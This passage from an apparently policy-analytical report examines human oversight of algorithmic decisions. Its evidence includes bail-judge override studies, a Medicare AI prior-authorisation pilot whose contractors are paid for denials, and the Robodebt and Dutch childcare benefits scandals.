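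Judges may override simply because they are stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers, which says nothing about their skill. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest scores. The measure of the judge's discretion is

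*misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released.*

A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a different cutoff scores zero. A positive score means the judge's ranking was worse than the algorithm's.

The second rate is the difficult one to estimate, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. They took all defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of these defendants the judge had released. Some judges had released nearly all of them. The researchers extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group had been released. For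 defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%. They repeated this at different risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had chosen.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than releasing the same share of people at random (standard error 14 points). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Of the people they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. If that estimate is right, the people they detained were on average less risky than the people they released.

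The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than the other judges and did not differ noticeably from them in experience, politics, race or gender. Former police officers were less likely to be in this group, but a court could not otherwise have identified its members from their CVs.

The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial officers, which predict more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges paid more attention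 to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to reliably identify the better ones, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the model. Still, judges who performed well in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second, so the differences are not just luck.

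These judges also had little chance to add information of their own. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant a question. A benefits official who can telephone a claimant has a better chance of learning something new. The method also does not carry over easily to decisions with several legitimate aims. For example, a sentencing judge who departs from a risk score may be considering what the offender deserves.

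Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, put the bail study in context by reviewing research on risk scores in criminal justice, including the first field experiment to randomise whether judges received them. Across 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without them. Another analysis of the same tool, the Public Safety Assessment, found that its recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, so overriding it could well be sensible.

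Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges defer too much to algorithms, and cite evidence from Virginia that recommendations lost influence over time, the reverse of what Spatola describes. Still, Albright estimates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. But few benefits reviewers have the status, job security and tradition of independence that judges have, so judges' resistance to a model is a poor guide to what junior officials will do.

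### Judges who paid no attention

Some reviewers never look at the model's output. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, which introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. Most judges ignored the tool, calling it "useless" or "a waste of time", and some did not know that their court was supposed to use it.

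Many judges worried about racial bias, and one objected, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But Pruss thinks distrust was a secondary cause, since most of them wanted more data when sentencing. After years of criticism at public hearings, the state's sentencing commission had stopped the tool from showing judges the risk scores, so it only encouraged them to order more information about defendants at low or high risk, usually a report from a probation officer. In many counties these reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. They could also take 60 days, and a defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail.

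The sentencing commission's own early analysis found that the tool had no effect. Reviewers might disregard a tool because its designers never found out what reviewers needed.

### Reluctant reviewers and a biased model

Reviewers can resist a model's advice and still pass on its bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre showed this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 members of the public, who served as the applicants, added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose did well.

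About a third of the professionals decided without a model. The others saw grades from one of two models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" model used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

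Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one, though neither group followed its model very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithmic advice, rather than automation bias.

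The generic model still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, those given the fair model showed no gender preference, and those given the generic model discriminated against women. A slight push in the same direction on every decision can have this effect, so frequent overrides don't prove that reviewers are protecting people from a biased model. The reviewers' own preferences also affected decisions, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

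The tasks were artificial, but Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals about their real work. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. In response, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The bail judges had a similar problem, since they could learn nothing about the conduct of people they had kept in jail.

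### What a reviewer can add

The best argument for keeping reviewers is that they may have information the model lacks. HIIG, a German research institute, gives examples from lending. An applicant's income may have dropped because they are receiving parental benefits, or they may own property that could secure the loan. A model without these facts will reject the applicant, but a risk analyst who has them can correct the decision. The letter buried in the benefits claimant's file is the same kind of information, but a reviewer needs time to find it.

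Staff who screen child welfare calls in Allegheny County overrode many of their model's erroneous scores, according to an evaluation that Green cites as an exception to the general pattern. Pruss describes research on the same county in which screeners reduced the gap between Black and white children that the model alone would have produced. The screeners considered each family's situation as a whole and accounted for information the model lacked.

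A second argument for human review is that it allows individual treatment. A model applies the same rule to everyone who looks alike in the data, so it is consistent but cannot account for a case its designers did not foresee. Green criticises human review but agrees that decisions involving ethical and contextual judgement need a person. He objects to asking the same official to be both strictly consistent and flexible without saying which should take priority.

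People may also be owed reasons from someone who has considered their case. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to preventing discrimination and to fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy. This argument requires reviewers to give the real reasons for a decision, but not to be more accurate than the model. An official who cannot see why the model flagged a claim can only repeat that it did, or make up a justification. If the purpose is to hear the claimant and explain the decision, an official who handles objections may do it better than one who approves files before the claimant has said anything.

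### When the model is more accurate

Institutions often adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Green adds that judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

Such a reviewer has little room for error. Suppose again that the benefits agency's model flags 5,000 claims and that reviewers catch half of the wrong flags. They will also reject some right ones. If accepting a wrong flag is as bad as rejecting a right one, the last column shows how many right flags they can reject before the agency would make fewer mistakes without reviewers.

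| Share of flags that are right | Wrong flags | Wrong flags caught | Right flags whose rejection cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 of 4,000 (12.5%) |
| 95% | 250 | 125 | 125 of 4,750 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 4,950 (0.5%) |

The two mistakes may well not be equally bad. If demanding money from someone who owes nothing is five times as bad as letting an overpayment go, reviewers can reject five times as many correct flags before they do more harm than good. With a model that is right 99% of the time, that is still only one correct flag in 40. An agency has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other before it can tell whether its reviewers are worth having.

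A reviewer who is less accurate than a model can still improve its decisions, but only by knowing when to override it. Officials who override the model whenever their own hunch differs will reduce accuracy to their own level, but they will improve it if they override only when they find a document the model never had. The better bail judges overrode as often as the others, but apparently for better reasons.

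European and British data protection authorities have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with a model too often. They have good reason to suspect rubber-stamping, but the guidance seems misguided because competent reviewers should agree more often as a model improves. An institution that sets reviewers a quota of disagreements will get arbitrary ones. The Wisconsin court that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence faced a similar difficulty. It defended the use of his risk score by saying he would have received the same sentence without it. Green replies that a score can't improve sentencing if it never changes a sentence.

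Doctors given access to a model more accurate than they are have failed to get its full benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases each, with or without access to a language model that is now well out of date. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Letting the model decide would have raised the scores, but the written cases already contained everything relevant, whereas at a bedside the doctor can examine the patient and notice what nobody has written down.

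If reviewers contribute mainly in unusual cases, having them check everything wastes much of their effort. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades and the kinds of answer the system tended to misjudge. This works only if somebody knows where the system is weak, and it misses errors elsewhere that the system makes with high confidence. But if a benefits reviewer checked every file, at four minutes each, and the model was right 99% of the time, the reviewer would come across one wrong flag, on average, in every six hours and forty minutes of work.

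## Where do decision-makers' interests part from the public's?

Reviewers who could catch a mistake may have little reason to look for it. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. When people decide with the help of a model, this problem arises at two levels, because the reviewer acts for the institution and the institution acts for the public.

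At the benefits agency, a manager cannot tell from a list of approvals which files a reviewer actually read. If the manager counts files per day, reviewers do best by working fast, although the agency would also like its demands to be correct. The public wants the agency to recover overpayments and to leave people alone if they owe nothing, but the agency's budget mainly reflects the first aim. When a frightened claimant pays money they never owed, the agency records the payment as money recovered.

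Making reviewers more loyal to the institution helps only where their interests differ from the institution's, not where the institution's differ from the public's. If an institution gains by turning people down, reviewers as loyal as the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed will turn more people down.

### Visible and invisible errors

Decision-makers also care about their reputations, and only some of their mistakes come to light. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders and judges can see an error only after a lenient decision. A lender finds out which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Bail judges are in the same position, so a reoffence can damage a judge's reputation, but an unnecessary detention rarely will.

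Unnecessary detention still does harm, but hardly any of it falls on the judge. Defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. McKay describes a Kentucky man, arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges in 2018, who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500 bail.

### A bail example

Some invented numbers show how far this can make a judge's interests differ from the public's. Suppose that releasing a defendant does the public 100 units of harm if the defendant reoffends and none otherwise, while detention always does 20. If the probability of reoffending is *p*, the expected harm from release is 100*p*, so release is better for the public when *p* is below 20%.

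The judge would bear 100 in blame for a reoffence but feels only 5 of the loss from detention, so the judge releases defendants only when 100*p* is less than 5, that is, when the risk of reoffence is below 5%. The judge therefore jails a defendant with a 15% risk, which means a loss of 20 for the public, when the expected loss from release was 15.

Now suppose the state recommends release. A judge who follows the recommendation can point to it if something goes wrong. If that halves the blame, the judge's expected loss from release falls to 50*p* and the threshold rises to 10%, which is still too strict but closer to what the public wants.

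Cover of this kind can also widen the gap. If the state recommends detention, a judge who releases someone anyway may face twice the blame, and will then release only defendants whose risk is below 2.5%. A lenient recommendation can push the threshold too high. If following it reduces the judge's blame to 10, the threshold rises to 50%, compared with the public's 20%. The table applies these cases to 800 defendants whose risks are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. The best rule would release 400 of them.

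| Recommendation, applied to every defendant | Blame for a reoffence | Judge releases below | Defendants released | Extra cost to the public compared with the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | 100 | 2,250 |
| Release, with some cover | 50 | 10% | 200 | 1,000 |
| Release, with almost full cover | 10 | 50% | 800 | 4,000 |
| Detain, with extra blame for departing from it | 200 | 2.5% | 50 | 3,063 |

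In practice, recommendations usually apply only up to a cut-off. Suppose the state gives judges almost full cover, but only for defendants whose risk is below 20%. The judge releases all of them and detains everyone else, because the old threshold of 5% still applies above the cut-off. Every decision is now the one the public would want, but only because somebody chose 20%. If they had chosen 8% or 35%, the judge would have released defendants up to that level instead. The judge still signs every order, but whoever sets the cut-off has most of the power, and a forum that questions only the judge will not hold them to account.

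### Recommendations without new information

Albright found evidence of such an effect in Kentucky, where judges usually set bail by telephone within a few minutes. A court officer described the case and could tell the judge the defendant's score on a points-based checklist, which rated the risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. On 8 June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring method did not change.

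This allowed Albright to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, which institutions usually introduce together. In her model, a judge requires money bail when

*chance of misconduct if released without money bail ÷ chance that money bail leads to detention*

is greater than

*judge's cost of a detention ÷ judge's cost of misconduct after a lenient decision.*

If money bail always led to detention, the figures in the example above would give 5 ÷ 100, the same 5% threshold. A lenient recommendation that reduces blame raises the second ratio, so fewer cases exceed it and judges should become more lenient. If recommendations only tell judges risk levels they already know, their decisions should not change.

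Albright tested these predictions in two ways, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The first, a difference-in-differences design, compared changes after the law in low- and moderate-risk cases with changes in high-risk cases. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

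The second design uses only cases near the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points counted as moderate risks and those with 14 as high risks, although they differed little. After the law, lenient decisions were 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Part of that gap came from the label "high" itself and from a jump in earlier felony convictions at the cut-off. Both existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. That leaves 6.2 percentage points, about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient decisions just above the cut-off.

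The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so some judges did receive new information. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright compared defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, who had the same recommendation. The low label raised the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 4.6 to 6.2 points. From this, she estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% in marginal cases.

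### Other explanations

These results are good evidence that the recommendation had an effect of its own, but weaker evidence that it worked by reducing blame. In the model, Albright assumes that judges can learn only the risk level from a recommendation. But "moderate" is vague, and a judge who hears that the state favours releasing moderate-risk defendants may take this as new information that they are less dangerous than the label suggests.

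One group of cases makes it less likely that this is the full explanation. Judges could see for themselves that people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the checklist's risk factors were safe to release, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Two other explanations fit those cases as well as blame does. The first is effort, because after the law judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation. Saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough, but even a small effort can discourage people from departing from a suggestion, as it did for the participants who checked AI-suggested labels. The second is deference. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature, regardless of who would have been blamed. Albright claims only that her findings are consistent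 with a change in incentives, and her two designs cannot separate that from deference or the effort of overriding.

She adds anecdotes in which blame does seem to matter. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor's office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill. The prosecutor then faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

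*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides stronger evidence that reputation matters. Judges seeking another term in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. An approaching election gives judges no information about a defendant and doesn't make it harder to override the algorithm, so fear of blame is the most likely reason.

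Pretrial misconduct hardly changed when judges followed the algorithm more often, even though most judges in the earlier bail study had made poor decisions when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. Elections are supposed to make judges serve the public, but here they seem mainly to have made judges avoid the one mistake that voters could see.

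Following an algorithm may not protect decision-makers from blame. In survey experiments, Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. They blamed the judge no less when an algorithm had recommended probation, apparently because some thought the judge should have relied more on independent judgement. But judges act on the blame they expect, and they may worry more about blame from an election opponent than from a typical voter. The experiments also tested only the public's reactions, so they cannot show whether officials adopt algorithms to avoid blame.

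### Whoever sets the cut-off

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model how a recommendation can directly change what a decision-maker prefers, as well as what they believe about the case. Albright draws on their work to argue that recommendations can bring decision-makers closer to the aims of a planner who weighs errors differently. Whether this helps the public depends on the planner's aims.

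Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so it set the cut-off for a lenient recommendation at a score of 14. About 90% of defendants scored below that, although judges had previously released only 32% without money bail. Matching what judges were already doing would have required a cut-off of 4. Both cut-offs use the same scores, so making the model more accurate could not show which was right.

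The same method can make decisions harsher. Albright cites a study by David Hausman, who found that US immigration authorities released 50% fewer people after their risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so he could not isolate the effect of the recommendations. Changing a tool's settings attracts less attention than changing a law, and the officers who sign individual decisions may have had no part in changing the tool.

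### Paying a contractor for denials

An institution's financial interests can conflict with the public's even when its reviewers do exactly what it asks. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, technology companies now use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for 13 outpatient services, including steroid injections for back pain.

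A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. Either way, the company decides whether Medicare pays, according to the Congressional Record (2026), although patients and doctors can appeal. So the public now relies on CMS, which relies on a contractor, which relies on a clinician.

The public has good reason to want some checks. Doctors also have interests of their own, since Medicare pays them for each procedure. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* reports that traditional Medicare made $34.0 billion in improper payments in 2026, or 7.3% of its payments. It cautions that many of these may be due to missing paperwork and that the figure does not measure fraud. Spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, rose nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

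The contractors' pay creates the opposite bias. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor can earn money when it refuses a request and the refusal stands, but earns nothing for approving one. To calculate the payment, CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends on the service in the region, then applies a discount, the contractor's percentage rate and an adjustment for quality. Critics put the highest rate at either 20% of savings (Mondaq's summary of a lawsuit against CMS) or 25% (HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*).

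CMS did not have to pay for reviews in this way. Hanson (2026) notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that it covers the review costs of the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims. CMS has also paid by results before. Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) reports that doctors and hospitals accused the Recovery Audit Contractors, whose pay had a similar structure, of denying claims aggressively.

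### The safeguards

CMS lets software approve requests by itself, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval as the aim wherever possible. A licensed clinician must review every denial, which puts the human check where a mistake would hurt the patient. But the clinician acts for a company that earns money only from denials. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics also expect automation bias, especially under heavy workloads.

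Early data from Texas suggest that human review does change decisions there. The pilot initially approved 62% of requests, and 84% after human review, according to figures from the lawsuit reported by Healthcare Dive. If these percentages refer to the same requests, people reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals. That many reversals would show that reviewers were not rubber-stamping refusals, but would also suggest that the first stage was a poor guide to the final decision. The final rate was below the 92% that the lawsuit gives for private Medicare Advantage plans, but those plans review a different mix of treatments.

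CMS also relies on financial penalties. A contractor loses its payment if a denial is overturned on appeal, receives only one payment per patient for a service, and covers the cost of every resubmitted request. Audits affect its quality score, and a low score reduces its pay. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found in CMS's reporting guide that the reduction is only 5–10%.

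A 10% penalty might not be enough to deter wrong denials. A contractor with 900 denials that stand and a perfect score earns as much as one with 1,000 and the full 10% reduction. Ignoring processing costs, the first contractor would therefore earn more if it added over 100 wrong denials that nobody overturned, even if they brought the full penalty. The real deterrent is the chance that CMS will use its stronger powers, which include withholding all payment and ending the contract.

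The appeals safeguard works only if someone appeals. The Paragon Health Institute, which supports the pilot, argues that prior authorisation is effective because 88% of denials go unappealed and most reversals happen when doctors correct their paperwork. But patients may also give up because they are ill or because their doctor has no time to resubmit. When a patient who needed the treatment gives up, the error stays hidden, as it does when a defendant who would have come to court is jailed, and the contractor keeps the payment.

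### What the lawsuit uncovered

Much of what the public knows about WISeR comes from a lawsuit. EFF asked CMS for its contracts with the vendors, any tests of their AI for accuracy or bias, and any audits. CMS did not answer, so EFF sued in March 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to government records. The suit did not try to stop the pilot.

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first release of about 1,000 pages of records. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington State, refused more requests than it approved. CMS says contractors should answer within 72 hours, but one request had been pending for 83 days. Doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited.

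These figures do not show how many refusals were wrong, or whether the payment scheme caused them. Contractors under the same scheme behaved differently. The Texas contractor eventually approved most requests. Ohio's told CMS that it would approve everything automatically until its software was ready, although it could earn nothing by doing so. Haste caused some of the trouble, since CMS launched the pilot about six months after announcing it.

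CMS's own actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot.

CMS replies that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and that contractors face penalties for inappropriate denials. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre responsible, told reporters that the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care", according to CBS News. The agency did use some of its powers. Hanson reports that it wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March. It told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio company, and questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix. The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility, while the Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not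 affected clinical review.

CMS later took formal action against Virtix for being slow. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny* (2026) notes that CMS's findings did not concern the accuracy of the company's AI. A regulator can find a missed deadline in a log, but someone has to reread the patient's file to find a wrong denial. If CMS checks speed more thoroughly than accuracy, contractors will have good reason to improve speed before accuracy.

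The pilot has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, and HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports their results for the first six months. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) reports no significant change in services outside the pilot, so the approval requirement is the likely cause. Money Talks News adds that the drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, so the chaotic start may explain part of the drop.

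Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The answer affects CMS's savings and the contractors' earnings only if an audit or appeal reveals it. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and follow what happened to the patients.

Congress could demand such a review or end the pilot. In May, its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would ban funding for the pilot, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary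 spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, Hanson reports, which gives opponents another chance to cut off funding.

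## What happened when no one stopped the people in charge?

Congress began arguing about WISeR within months of its launch. In four earlier cases, institutions relied on a faulty system for two to twenty years, although people inside and outside the institutions had evidence that it was wrong. The cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system and the British Post Office's Horizon accounts.

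Artificial intelligence played very little part in these cases. Robodebt divided a person's income by a number of fortnights, MiDAS compared two sets of records and applied fixed rules, and Horizon was accounting software with bugs. Only the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from data, and a harsh repayment rule probably did more damage there than the model. But in each case an institution assumed a computer's output was correct and left the person affected to disprove it. The same can happen just as easily with a model, and a model's errors would be harder to find than Robodebt's, which lasted more than four years even though anyone with a set of payslips could check its arithmetic.

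### Robodebt

Australia pays social security according to what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the tax office's figures with what people had declared. If someone could not explain a discrepancy, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and demanded repayment for any fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

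In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, in which she earns nothing. Averaging spreads her earnings across all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each fortnight on benefit, or A$2,600 in all. The department could add a 10% penalty, even though she declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

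Staff used to catch such errors. According to the overview of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt's designers planned 866,857 reviews, and the savings they promised depended on keeping officers out of most of them. They deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

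The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 said legislation would be needed. By early March, officials had prepared a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required.

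The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, began an inquiry in early 2017 amid press reports that people were being pursued for debts they did not owe. Officials supplied a new legal opinion in favour of averaging but not the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they provided it but falsely said the scheme had changed since then. The department's staff contributed heavily to the Ombudsman's report, which concluded that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers and officials then cited the report against all critics, so the scheme was better protected than it would have been without an inquiry.

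Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled individual debts because an average cannot prove what anyone earned in a given fortnight. The department could have appealed to settle the point, but it complied with each order and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018, a law firm also advised in draft that averaging was unlawful, but nobody acted on the advice or had the firm complete it.

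It took two court cases to end the scheme. In the first, the government wiped the claimant's debt in May 2019, shortly before the hearing, so the court had nothing to decide, according to an interview published by the University of Sydney (2023). The department finally consulted the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November, the government stopped raising debts this way and conceded the second case.

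By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, about A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) gives these figures and also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the rest. It settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021, then agreed to pay another A$475 million after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. Beach, the judge, approved the second settlement in June 2026. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement.

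### The investigation of Robodebt's officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023, in a sealed chapter of its report. They included Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services. The NACC at first declined to investigate. It argued that the Royal Commission had already explored the matter fully and that significant new evidence was unlikely, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*.

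People complained about this decision to the NACC's inspector, who found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired High Court judge reconsidered the referrals, and an investigation began in April 2025 without the commissioner. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager, had intentionally misled officials at the other department about averaging while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it.

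The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. The law prevents a court from using what they told investigators against them, and the NACC concluded that the remaining admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Withnell had told investigators that he always knew the proposal involved averaging and that he had written the changes that made it look otherwise. The NACC had been wrong to expect little new evidence, but what it found could support only a public finding.

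The Australian Public Service Commission separately found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. Several had already left, which limited what it could do to them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law to allow formal disciplinary declarations against former officials.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

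Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority paid it in advance and checked eligibility afterwards. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost, officials could reclaim the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, even if only a small amount was missing. Parents whom officials judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

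From 2013, the authority also used a self-learning model to choose applications for checking. Amnesty International later reported that nationality was one of the model's risk factors, and that the officials who reviewed the documents were not told why an application had scored highly. The rule they worked under also made no allowance for how trivial a mistake was.

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation in August 2017, after investigating how the authority had stopped the allowances of 232 families.

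Parents went to court for years, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing rule. It changed its position in October 2019, after journalists and a few persistent members of parliament exposed the affair. The tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the courts shared responsibility for it.

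The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. But prime minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election two months later, and he stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors decided against a criminal case over the tax authority's conduct. The authority had run the model itself, so there was no outside vendor to pursue.

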